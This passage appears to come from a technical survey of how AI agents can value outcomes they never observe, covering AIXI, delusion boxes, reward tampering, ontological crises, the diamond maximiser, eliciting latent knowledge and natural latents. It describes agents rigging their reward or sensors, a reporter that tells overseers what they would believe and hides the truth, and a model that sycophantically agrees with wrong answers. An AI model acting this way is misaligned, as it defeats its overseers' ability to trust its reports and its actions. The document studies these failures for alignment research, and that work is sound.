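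The theory does bear on design when someone copies an agent. In the questions and answers added to *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), Müller says that one application of the theory is working out what an AI should believe when it is copied. Suppose an engineer is about to copy a program onto four computers, and one of them takes three fewer bits to specify than each of the others. A Solomonoff-style prior weights the four in the ratio 8 : 1 : 1 : 1, so the program assigns a probability of 8/11 to finding itself on the computer with the shortest specification. Counting each copy equally gives every computer a probability of 1/4. If the engineer scores the predictions of all four copies afterwards, the average log loss is about 2.7 bits with the Solomonoff-style weights and 2 bits with equal counting.

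An engineer who wants the copies to predict well on average should have them set their probabilities by counting copies, whatever the truth about private chances. Müller could reply that this measures the wrong thing, since private chances are not proportions of copies, but the engineer can only measure the copies.

World 1 and world 2 give the agent the same self states, and for Müller the self state is all there is to say about the agent. He says it is a mistake to ask whether one lives in "base reality" or in a perfect, isolated simulation of it, and asking which world the agent is in would be the same mistake. The physicalist agent's probability of 0.8 for world 1 would then not be the probability of any fact about the agent. But the person who wants lamp B on may be behind the wall, looking at it. Lamp B is part of that person's self state and of the world that best explains that state,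 so even a designer who accepts algorithmic idealism has a reason to give the agent hypotheses about the lamp.

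## Valuing outcomes the agent will never observe

A utility function scores how good each outcome is, and the agent chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. A history-based utility depends only on the agent's actions and observations. A world-based utility depends on the state of the world, whether or not the agent observes it. Wanting lamp B to be on is a world-based goal. An agent with a history-based utility can pursue this goal only if its utility function includes an estimate of lamp B's state.

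### Which button to press

Suppose lighting lamp B has a utility of 1 and nothing else has any value. The physicalist agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to world 1, where the red button lights lamp B, and pressing red therefore has an expected utility of 0.8. The expected utility is 0.2 for pressing green and 0 for pressing nothing, so the agent presses red.

A second agent values only its sensor readings, and counts each reading of 1 as worth 1. The red and green buttons both produce that reading, so the agent is indifferent between them. If the red button failed to light lamp A even once in a million presses, this agent would press green, and lamp B would probably stay dark.

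The same problem arises with any utility on observations alone, and part of it remains even if the utility also depends on actions. Let U(h) be the utility of history h. In world w, a policy π has an expected utility of

Σ P(h | w, π) × U(h), summed over all histories h

If two worlds give every history the same probability under every policy, the two sums are equal term by term. Each policy is then worth the same in both worlds, so moving probability from one world to the other can't change the agent's choice. The second agent would make the same choice if world 2 had a probability of 0.99, whereas the physicalist agent would switch to green.

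### Converting one kind of utility into the other

A history records actions as well as observations, so a history-based utility can value "pressed red, saw 1" more highly than "pressed green, saw 1". The designer can use this to reproduce any world-based goal. Let V(w, h) be the value of world w when history h occurs in it. The utility of a history is then the expected value of the world, given that history:

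U(h) = Σ P(w | h) × V(w, h), summed over all worlds w

This gives "pressed red, saw 1" a utility of 0.8 and "pressed green, saw 1" a utility of 0.2, so the history-based agent presses red too.

The conversion works because the order of averaging doesn't matter. To evaluate a policy, the physicalist agent averages over worlds and over the histories that could occur in each. The history-based agent averages over histories, and its utility function has already averaged over the worlds that each history might belong to. Both get the same total:

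Σ P(h | π) × U(h) = Σ P(w) × P(h | w, π) × V(w, h)

The first sum is over histories and the second is over worlds and histories.

A debate about AIXI in 2012 produced a version of this result. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that an agent of this kind can optimize only its input, not parts of the world it can't observe. The world's program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so Mennen proposed in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* that the utility function take both as inputs. *Save the princess: a tale of AIXI and utility*, an online post, then proved that giving each environment its own utility function allows exactly the same choices as a single utility function on histories. One direction of the proof is the averaging above. The other is trivial, because a designer can give every environment the same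 history-based function.

### A second inference inside the utility function

One objection is that the conversion only hides the physicalist reasoning in the utility function. The 0.8 is the physicalist agent's probability for world 1. The history-based agent's predictor doesn't contain this probability, so the utility function has to supply it. If the agent later received evidence about lamp B, the utility function would also have to update the probability by Bayes' rule.

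This objection is correct about the designer's work. A table with three entries is enough for the lamps, but a robot whose camera frames are 66 million bits long has far too many possible histories for a table. Its utility function would have to calculate the value of a history from the worlds that could have produced it, so the designer still needs a prior over worlds. The conversion does prove that nobody could tell from the two agents' choices which kind of utility each had.

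Keeping the two inferences separate can also cause strange behaviour. Suppose the designer adds a window that lets the agent look at lamp B after pressing red. The utility function assigns a probability of 0.8 to the lamp being on, but the predictor, which has its own prior, assigns only 0.5 to the agent seeing it on. If the agent doesn't look, its utility is 0.8. If it looks, it expects a utility of 1 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 0.5. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.3 in utility to avoid looking, although looking has no effect on the lamp.

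This can't happen if the predictor and the utility function share one set of probabilities, because the average of an agent's possible later estimates then equals its present estimate. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the rule with milk in a fridge. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change anyone's belief about the milk, but seeing the milk should.

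A designer could get a shared set of probabilities by letting the utility function examine the programs that AIXI already uses for prediction. A commenter on *Save the princess* replied that the agent keeps these programs because they predict its sensory input. If the true world is too complex to be among them, they may predict the input well and still be wrong about whatever the utility depends on.

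This could matter even when the true world is among the programs, as in the lamp example. A five-bit program that leaves out lamp B had about 96 per cent of the weight, and the two lamp worlds shared the rest in the ratio 4 to 1. If the designer gives the five-bit program a value of zero, pressing red has an expected utility of about 0.03 and pressing green about 0.008. The agent still prefers red, but if pressing either button reduced utility by 0.05, it would press neither. The physicalist agent would still press red, because its expected utility from doing so is 0.8 before the reduction.

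The conversion also makes the utility harder to compute. Even if a program can approximate each environment's utility from below, the conversion divides by the uncomputable probability that AIXI assigns to the history. The estimates still converge, but they can now move down as well as up.

### Preference solipsism and the delusion box

Bensinger calls an agent a "preference solipsist" if its ultimate values all concern its own state. AIXI is one because its reward is part of its percept. Suppose people reward an AIXI-like robot for scientific discoveries. Once the robot learns how its hardware works, it will find that the state of its reward circuit predicts its rewards better than any discovery does. It will then try to control the circuit directly. Bensinger accepts that this is not a mistake by AIXI's own standard, but the people wanted discoveries. *Universal agents and utility functions*,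 the post Mennen was answering, compares AIXI's rewards to bars on a screen, which AIXI wants to be as high as possible but does not connect to any pattern in the world.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this behaviour with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors, and runs whatever program the agent sends it. At first it passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four agents that value different things.

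| Agent | What it values | Does it keep using the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Yes | The box can always report the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Quickly reaching a goal defined by observations | Yes | The box can display the shortest sequence that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Yes | The box can produce an easy sequence |
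| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | No | The output of its own program tells it nothing about the environment |

The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent compares two bounds. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. The maximum reward is 1. Using the box is worth at least p per step, while not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p). The first bound is larger when p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

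The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because the value of its goal halves with every step of delay. If the box can display success in three steps and real success takes ten, a probability above 1/128 is enough. *Save the princess* gives an example of the same weakness. Designers want an agent to rescue a damsel in distress, so they assign high utility to the experiences they expect a rescuer to have, but the agent gets those experiences by playing Super Mario.

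The reinforcement-learning agent needs to change only its reward, so it can still watch the world through its other observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. There, a reinforcement-learning agent with a box behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can lose reward only if something changes its code.

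These arguments are not complete proofs, but the reasoning about rewards is hard to fault. A history-based utility doesn't always lead to self-delusion, however. The knowledge-seeking agent is an important exception, whose utility is the negative of the probability that the prior assigned to the history. But a general desire for knowledge gives an agent no reason to turn lamp B on.

### Model-based utility functions

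Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a solution based on how people seem to value things. As he writes, he can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and cares whether they are happy. He judges this from his mental model of the house. He can also watch a film without changing his beliefs about the dogs, because he knows the film is make-believe.

In Hibbard's design, the agent first learns a model q of its environment, then calculates utility from the model's internal states. If z is a possible history of those states,

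U(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over all z

This is the conversion from world-based to history-based utility, with the states of one learned model in place of a set of worlds.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can directly observe a variable that takes a random new value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches the variable's current value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it replaced its observations with invented ones, it could only guess and would average 0.5, so it leaves its real observations alone.

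In his other example, neither of the agent's two sensors shows the variable that matters. The agent can infer it from what the sensors showed earlier, but the usual pattern has a 1 per cent chance of breaking on each step. If the agent blinded itself, it would gradually lose track of the variable, so it has a reason to keep watching.

For this to work, the utility function has to take account of actions. Suppose the agent in the two-lamp example had both a window and a delusion box that could make lamp B look lit. If utility depended only on observations, the false picture would count as success. If the history also includes the agent's action of switching on the box, the picture is no longer evidence about the lamp, and the estimate does not change.

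However, Hibbard's agents keep their sensors working because they need information. In the original two-lamp example, no reading gives any information about lamp B. A model-based agent there would neither gain nor lose by using a delusion box, so the designer can't rely on it to protect its sensor. Hibbard makes a similar point about deterministic environments, where an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything.

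He also asks whether an agent might rewrite its utility function so that deluding itself would give it high utility. Under some assumptions, including that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, he proves that it won't. The agent judges the change by its current utility function, and by that standard the rewritten agent would do worse.

Everitt and Hutter compare the two approaches with a pair of formulas. An agent that values reward maximizes the first, and an agent that values the state of the world maximizes the second:

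Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r, summed over states s and rewards r

Σ P(s | a) × u(s), summed over states s

The second formula doesn't contain the reward, so tampering with the reward signal can't raise it. A chess agent of the first kind would try to make its sensor report a win, while one of the second kind would try to win on the board. Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people pleasant delusions, which only the first agent would enter.

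The second formula requires someone to write u, which is difficult for a vague goal such as making people happy, and harder still if the agent represents states in a neural network that its designers can't interpret. In Hibbard's approach, the designer supplies a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for something in its learned model that fits. It may find nothing, and a match may fail when the agent revises its model. Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids this problem by defining values over which programs are running, but then any sufficiently good simulation of the lamp counts as the lamp.

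Everitt and Hutter suggest learning u from rewards while forbidding some actions. The agent has one set of beliefs about the reward it will receive in a state and another about what the state is worth. It considers only actions that lead to states where the two agree. Suppose a chess agent knows nothing about which positions win, and gives each of the rewards −1, 0 and 1 a probability of 1/3. If it rigged its sensor, it would predict a reward of 1 with near certainty. The two sets of beliefs would then disagree, so the agent can't choose to rig the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent with this restriction maximizes the expected value of the state. They leave open how to build reliable beliefs that agree whenever the sensor works properly.

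### A ship beyond the horizon

The laws of physics can hide outcomes from an agent, just as the wall hides lamp B. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky imagines launching a spaceship at nearly the speed of light towards a distant supercluster. By the time the crew set up a colony, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from getting back. He asks whether the colony is worth creating for the sake of the people who would live there.

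An agent that values only its own observations can't count the colonists' happiness as a benefit. It would see the launch and its cost, and its observations would be the same if the ship vanished on crossing the horizon. A physicalist agent can value the colony, but it needs a reason to believe that the ship will continue to exist after it crosses.

Yudkowsky believes that things still exist after they cross the cosmological horizon, because the equations that best explain past observations imply that they do. He calls this belief in the "implied invisible". A universe in which things vanish at the horizon needs an extra law, and the prior penalizes extra laws. If the law took 20 bits to state, its odds would be about one in a million. The prior doesn't penalize a universe for being large, because description length depends on the code for the laws, not on the number of stars that obey them.

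He contrasts this with belief in an "additional invisible", such as a particular photon hitting a speck of dust after leaving our part of the universe. Tested laws don't imply the speck, so he would leave its probability at its prior value. Lamp B resembles the speck more than the ship, since both lamp worlds fit all the evidence and only two bits of description length favour world 1. Unlike an agent that acts for the colonists, which relies mainly on physics, an agent that presses red relies on its designer's choice of description language.

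### The case for valuing only experience

That dependence on language is the best argument for a utility based on the agent's observations. In a language where the worlds took 13 and 11 bits, the physicalist agent would press green, and no experience would show that either choice was wrong. An agent that values sensor readings doesn't have to choose between hypotheses that no data can distinguish. One commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* applies the same reasoning to the whole universe. Someone who thinks nothing exists beyond what can affect them expects the same experiences as Yudkowsky, so the commenter sees no point in arguing about it.

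Values about unobservable things can also give absurd hypotheses great influence. Yudkowsky imagines undetectable demons that will torture an enormous number of people if anyone says the word "Niblick", and concedes that such cases are a problem in theory. If the demons take 100 bits to describe, their weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But a short description can specify far more than 2¹⁰⁰ victims, so an agent that adds up all suffering might spend its life avoiding the word. Bounding the agent's utility would prevent this, but an agent that values only its observations can ignore the demons even if its utility is unbounded.

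Another commenter offers a counterexample in which a sealed black box tortures a person for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. Nobody outside will ever observe the torture, but the commenter still thinks it is very bad. A defender of experience-based values can agree, since the prisoner has experiences. But the agent doesn't receive those experiences, so it needs hypotheses about what is happening inside the box before it can care about them. The defence therefore works only for an agent that should care about nothing except its own inputs, which may be true of a thermostat or a program that forecasts sensor readings but isn't true of a robot that is supposed to care about other people.

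### When the observation stream stops

An agent's observations may also end, and the utility function must then assign a value to an unfinished history. Some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output, and the probability lost this way is called the semimeasure loss.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) consider the case where the probabilities AIXI assigns to its next percept sum to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the agent's probability of dying, since an agent that gets no percept can't act again. They prove that AIXI's usual formula treats death as entering a state where every later reward is 0.

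The choice of scale for rewards can therefore determine whether the agent tries to stay alive. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.6 on every step. Death is worth 0, so the agent tries to stay alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent expects −0.4 on every step and prefers to die. With ordinary probabilities, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy by the same amount and leave the agent's preferences unchanged. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are zero or more, and seeks it if they are all negative.

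They also show that AIXI's estimated risk of death falls towards zero as it survives, whatever the real risk. Each new percept eliminates the programs that had stopped by then. However, AIXI may still expect to die if it takes an action it has never tried.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that the missing probability is a chance of death, because a program that stops printing may only have failed to predict what comes next. On this view, the agent doesn't know what comes next, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that assumes the worst continuation, much as an infra-Bayesian agent would.

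Their example has two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards count for 1/2 on the first step, 1/4 on the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. Under the usual formula, always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, because the chance of still receiving rewards also halves at each step.

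If the missing probability represents ignorance, action 2 is worth more, because the only possible rewards in this example are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 on every step, not 0. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. Normalisation, which ignores programs that stop, raises this value to 2.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
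|---|---|---|
| Death, with reward 0 afterwards | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, so the first two treatments give the same result. Wyeth and Hutter show that assuming the worst can make the value of a policy easier to approximate, but they admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

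AIXI extends to utility functions that don't depend on rewards, provided that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to total utility. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent gets 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, it always does better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

The extended version lets a designer give any value to a history that ends. Suppose that pressing the red button left lamp B on for years but destroyed the agent at once. An agent that valued its own rewards, with 0 for death, would have no reason to press it. A designer who wanted the lamp on could set the value of the history that ends to the expected value of the world, given that the agent's observations ended there. But a program that has stopped printing observations may not describe what happens next. To calculate this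 value, the agent needs a hypothesis in which lamp B stays on after the agent is destroyed.

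## Keeping values attached to the world when the model changes

An agent can pursue a goal about lamp B only if its utility function refers to something in its model that represents lamp B. A designer who writes the model by hand can easily arrange this, but a learning agent revises its model, and the new one may contain nothing that fits the old description of the goal. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model without atoms, its goal is no longer defined.

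### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary program that has unlimited computing power and tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems exactly defined, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the designer may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, or how to find them in the program's model.

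Diamonds could be hard to find in AIXI's models, because only the outputs of its programs have a fixed meaning. One program might predict a webcam's output by simulating a different universe, where an advanced civilization works out the next bit. To count real diamonds, the utility function would have to locate that civilization and decode its thoughts about diamonds in our universe.

Arbital's "AIXI-atomic" avoids this search by considering only simulated universes of classical atoms, all with the same observation map. Suppose each atom is a record in the simulation, with its atomic number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the carbon records whose lists contain exactly four other carbon atoms.

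The design fails when experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and would keep counting carbon atoms. AIXI-atomic can't do this, because it gives zero probability to every universe that contains protons. Its simplest remaining explanation is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. Nobody knows what it would do as a result, but we have little reason to expect it to make the diamonds its designers wanted.

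Adding quantum universes to the hypothesis space isn't enough. Suppose the agent gives them a probability of 99.9999 per cent, but its utility function counts no 6s in them and returns zero whatever the agent does. The agent's choices then depend entirely on the other hypotheses, which have a combined probability of one in a million.

Building today's physics into the agent only postpones the problem, since physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may find something more fundamental. The agent's way of representing diamonds will probably change even sooner. A practical agent would think about an aeroplane's wings when studying its flight and about atoms when studying its paint, and switching to a more efficient representation of either could break its link to the utility function. Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses a fixed list of programs instead of a fixed list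 of particles, but it counts a good enough simulation of a diamond as a diamond.

The agent could ask its programmers what they meant, but it would first have to find them, and its definition of a programmer may also mention carbon atoms. Some of its questions would be about values. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so an agent that discovers neutrons must decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon for its goal. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people can disagree about even when they know all the facts about its brain.

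### De Blanc's maps between models

De Blanc proposed a method for carrying a utility function from an old model to a new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states and the same possible actions and observations. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes.

The method is to find two maps between the models. F takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and G does the same in the other direction. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of the old states that F assigns to it. With good maps, each model can be used to predict the effects of actions in the other. For example, one should be able to predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state with F, taking the action in the old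 model, and translating the result back with G.

Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables of transition probabilities for action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of observation probabilities. The method chooses F and G to minimize

Σ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ G T₀ˣ F) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ F T₁ˣ G)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ F) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ G), summed over actions x

The products read from right to left. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over all starting states. For each state, the divergence is the extra log loss from predicting with the second distribution when the first is correct.

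De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search from random starting points found several candidate pairs of maps, and the best pair from ten runs gave this translation:

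| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as it should. If its goal had been to stand in the old cell 3, the new cell 4 would have a utility of 1 and the new cell 3 about 0.5.

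No pair of maps could be perfect, because crossing the corridor takes four moves in the new model and three in the old. For example, moving right from the new cell 2 takes the agent to the new cell 3. The translated prediction goes from the old cell 2 to the old cell 3, but G maps the old cell 3 back to the new cell 3 with a probability of only 0.283, so the loss on that prediction is about 1.8 bits.

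De Blanc concedes that the method is ad hoc, works only for finite models of this kind, and takes too much computation for large ones. It also doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or new sensors and motors. In practice, he expects a programmer to write the utility function for one model and have it translated to all the others before switching the agent on, so the agent would need a list of possible models in advance.

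The two lamps show another problem. Suppose an agent believes it is in world 1, where the red button lights lamp B, and has a utility of 1 when lamp B is on. A trusted engineer then tells it that it is in world 2, where the green button lights lamp B. De Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone labels their states. In both models, pressing red leads to one state in which the sensor reads 1, and pressing green leads to another. The structures are identical, so the maps with zero error match "after red" in world 2 with "after red" in world 1. The agent keeps pressing red, and lamp B stays off. Labeling lamp B in both models would prevent this, but a learned model doesn't come with labels.

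### The pointers problem

An AI that serves people has to translate between their models of the world and its own. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend on latent variables in people's models, which people infer rather than observe directly. Eyes receive light, but people care about trees, cars and each other. They also care about how things really are, not just their estimates.

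Wentworth's problem is to explain what it means for each of these variables to correspond to something in the world, or in another model, and to identify what that something is. Some variables correspond to nothing. For example, a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

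An AI might try to avoid the problem by showing people pictures of possible futures and asking them to rank the futures. Wentworth imagines a future with a genocide in an obscure country. Few of the pictures would show it, so people would rank this future about as highly as a peaceful one. They would rank a future lower only if mass graves appeared in the news, and the AI might conclude that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

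If the AI asked people to rank its possible actions instead, they would have to predict the consequences themselves. Some actions might not fit into their models of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's. The AI could also study people's behaviour, but their choices depend on their estimates of the consequences, and the AI couldn't learn from those choices how much people value the happiness of others they can't affect.

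The AI may predict badly if it plans with a human model, but its own model may lack the variables that people care about. Wentworth is more hopeful about trees than about ghosts, because trees are a repeated pattern that helps any observer make predictions, even one with a very different model. For ghosts, the AI could try to learn how people would want their values revised. People have often stopped believing in things they cared about, and they have views on which revisions were reasonable.

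### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the translation problem into one about training. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor receives a plan of action and recent images from a camera, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might remove the diamond and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera.

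The predictor has to take the screen into account to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The obvious method is to train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answers, but two very different reporters would do equally well on them. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports where it is. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video.

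| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a screen | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the first two rows. Human mistakes in the data also favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people answer 2 per cent of the training cases wrongly, an ideal human simulator reproduces these errors and scores 100 per cent, while an ideal direct translator scores 98 per cent.

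One remedy is to collect harder examples by having people set up tricks themselves and label the results, since they would know what they had done. But a reporter could simulate a more careful person who checks for every trick people can think of, and it would still miss a trick that used unknown physics. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network may still find useful patterns more efficiently than any research process people can follow. If people adopted the best predictive model as their own, it might have no variable for diamonds, which is the same problem the diamond maximiser faces.

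Another remedy is to penalize some feature of the human simulator. The last penalty in the table comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, and the others come from Christiano and colleagues.

| What training penalizes | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning | A larger predictor can make translation more complex, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size |
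| Computing time | The translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made | Human reasoning may be cheap to simulate on the training questions |
| Use of late steps in the prediction | The translator needs only the diamond's location, while the simulator needs the finished video | Once a thief has rigged the camera, it is already clear what people will believe |
| Answers that are easy to predict | The translator distinguishes events that look the same on camera | A reporter can vary its answers at random |

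*Prizes for ELK proposals* lists conditions that make the problem especially hard. For example, each human concept might depend on a fixed fraction of the predictor's variables. If the fraction is one in a hundred and the predictor has a billion variables, the translator has to read ten million of them to find one diamond.

Christiano and colleagues reject any strategy that fails in a single conceivable case. Such a failure proves only that the strategy isn't guaranteed to work, and they agree it is plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator anyway. They focus on the worst case because a method that works on today's systems may stop working soon after AI surpasses human abilities, perhaps without much warning. A system's fluency in English doesn't show that training produced the direct translator, because a human simulator would also talk fluently about diamonds.

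### Matching latent variables: work from 2025 and 2026

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when translation is certain to be possible. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for the whole connection between the two parts. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

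1. **Mediation.** Given the variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
2. **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, because Bob's variable has to carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, which includes the value of Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her variable on their own.

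Temperature is a good example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring the temperature of either of two separate regions gives the temperature of both. Once that temperature is known, the detailed motions in one region reveal almost nothing about those in the other. De Blanc's agent could therefore keep its goal about temperature when it adopted a quantum model, as long as the new model explained why the two regions have the same temperature.

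The theorem also allows for small errors in the two conditions. Suppose someone considers all biases of a coin equally likely, then tosses it in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias, which explains the connection between the batches, determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

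However, the guarantee has large gaps. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, but people mostly want help from an AI that predicts better than they do. It doesn't cover the SmartVault when a thief puts a screen in front of every camera, because no single recording then determines whether the diamond is there. Lamp B also fails the redundancy condition, since the agent's readings contain no information about it.

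Natural latents may be easier to find in data under a looser definition that allows some randomness. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The post's proof that such a triple implies the existence of a natural latent under the stricter definition contained an invalid step, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

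Other researchers study whether separately trained networks learn the same latent variables. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that this happens in embedded deep linear networks, a simple class. Two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data by stochastic gradient descent, learn the same representation in every layer, up to a rotation. This is surprising because most of the solutions with the lowest loss don't have this property. The proof also suggests at least six ways the match can fail. Even with a perfect match, the designer would still have to find the rotation and work out which direction, if any, represents diamonds.

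*Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that earlier methods found where latent variables fit into a causal structure but not what they mean. It uses several language models together to identify those meanings. This could help when a variable matches a familiar concept, but a human simulator would also provide a plausible name.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests a method inspired by the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. During training, each prompt describes the flaws of the evaluator that will score the answer. Afterwards, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for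 agreeing, and the prompt stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. When the prompt later described an evaluator that gave no credit for false agreement, the model wrongly agreed 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to reduce false agreement.

The result is encouraging, but training already rewarded the honest answer whenever agreeing earned less than 1 point, so the model only had to extend this pattern to a stricter evaluator. A second experiment was more demanding, because every training example was politically slanted. A model trained with labels describing each example's slant, then asked for unbiased answers, was even-handed in 64.8 per cent of cases, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained on the same examples without labels and 49.4 per cent for one trained with randomly assigned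 labels. But the original model, without this training, scored 82 per cent when asked for unbiased answers. Neither experiment tests whether a model will report something that no evaluator could detect, as the SmartVault's reporter must.

### Utilities that never need translating

An agent that values only its observations has no ontological crisis as long as its sensors stay the same. In de Blanc's corridor, an agent whose goal is to see the right end walks right until it sees it, whether it believes the corridor has four cells or five. It needs no maps between models. An agent that wants a certain reading from an instrument could also keep its goal through any revolution in physics. The designer can define the goal before switching the agent on, and no later translation can corrupt it.

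The drawback is that the goal stays tied to the readings even when they no longer indicate what the designer wanted. A delusion box that displayed the right end would satisfy the corridor agent's goal just as well. De Blanc rejects the approach for this reason.

A history-based utility function can include an estimate of the state of the world, but the designer has to choose the rule for making that estimate. A chemist in 1900 might have defined diamond by a set of readings for its hardness and how much it bends light. If an agent with this definition later discovered a crystal that gave the same readings and was easier to make, it would make that instead, even if it knew the crystal contained no carbon, because its utility function would still count the crystal as diamond. A utility function that checks for carbon atoms can at least report an error when it finds none, which gives the designer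 a chance to step in.

A utility function defined on observations has the advantage of a fixed meaning only until somebody changes the sensors. If an engineer gives a robot a camera with a different resolution, a utility function defined on the old frames doesn't assign values to the new ones. De Blanc's method can't help, because it assumes that both models have the same observations. To match the old frames with the new, the engineer has to work out what both cameras would record of the same scene, which requires a description of the scene.

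## Observation-based and hidden-state world models in reinforcement learning

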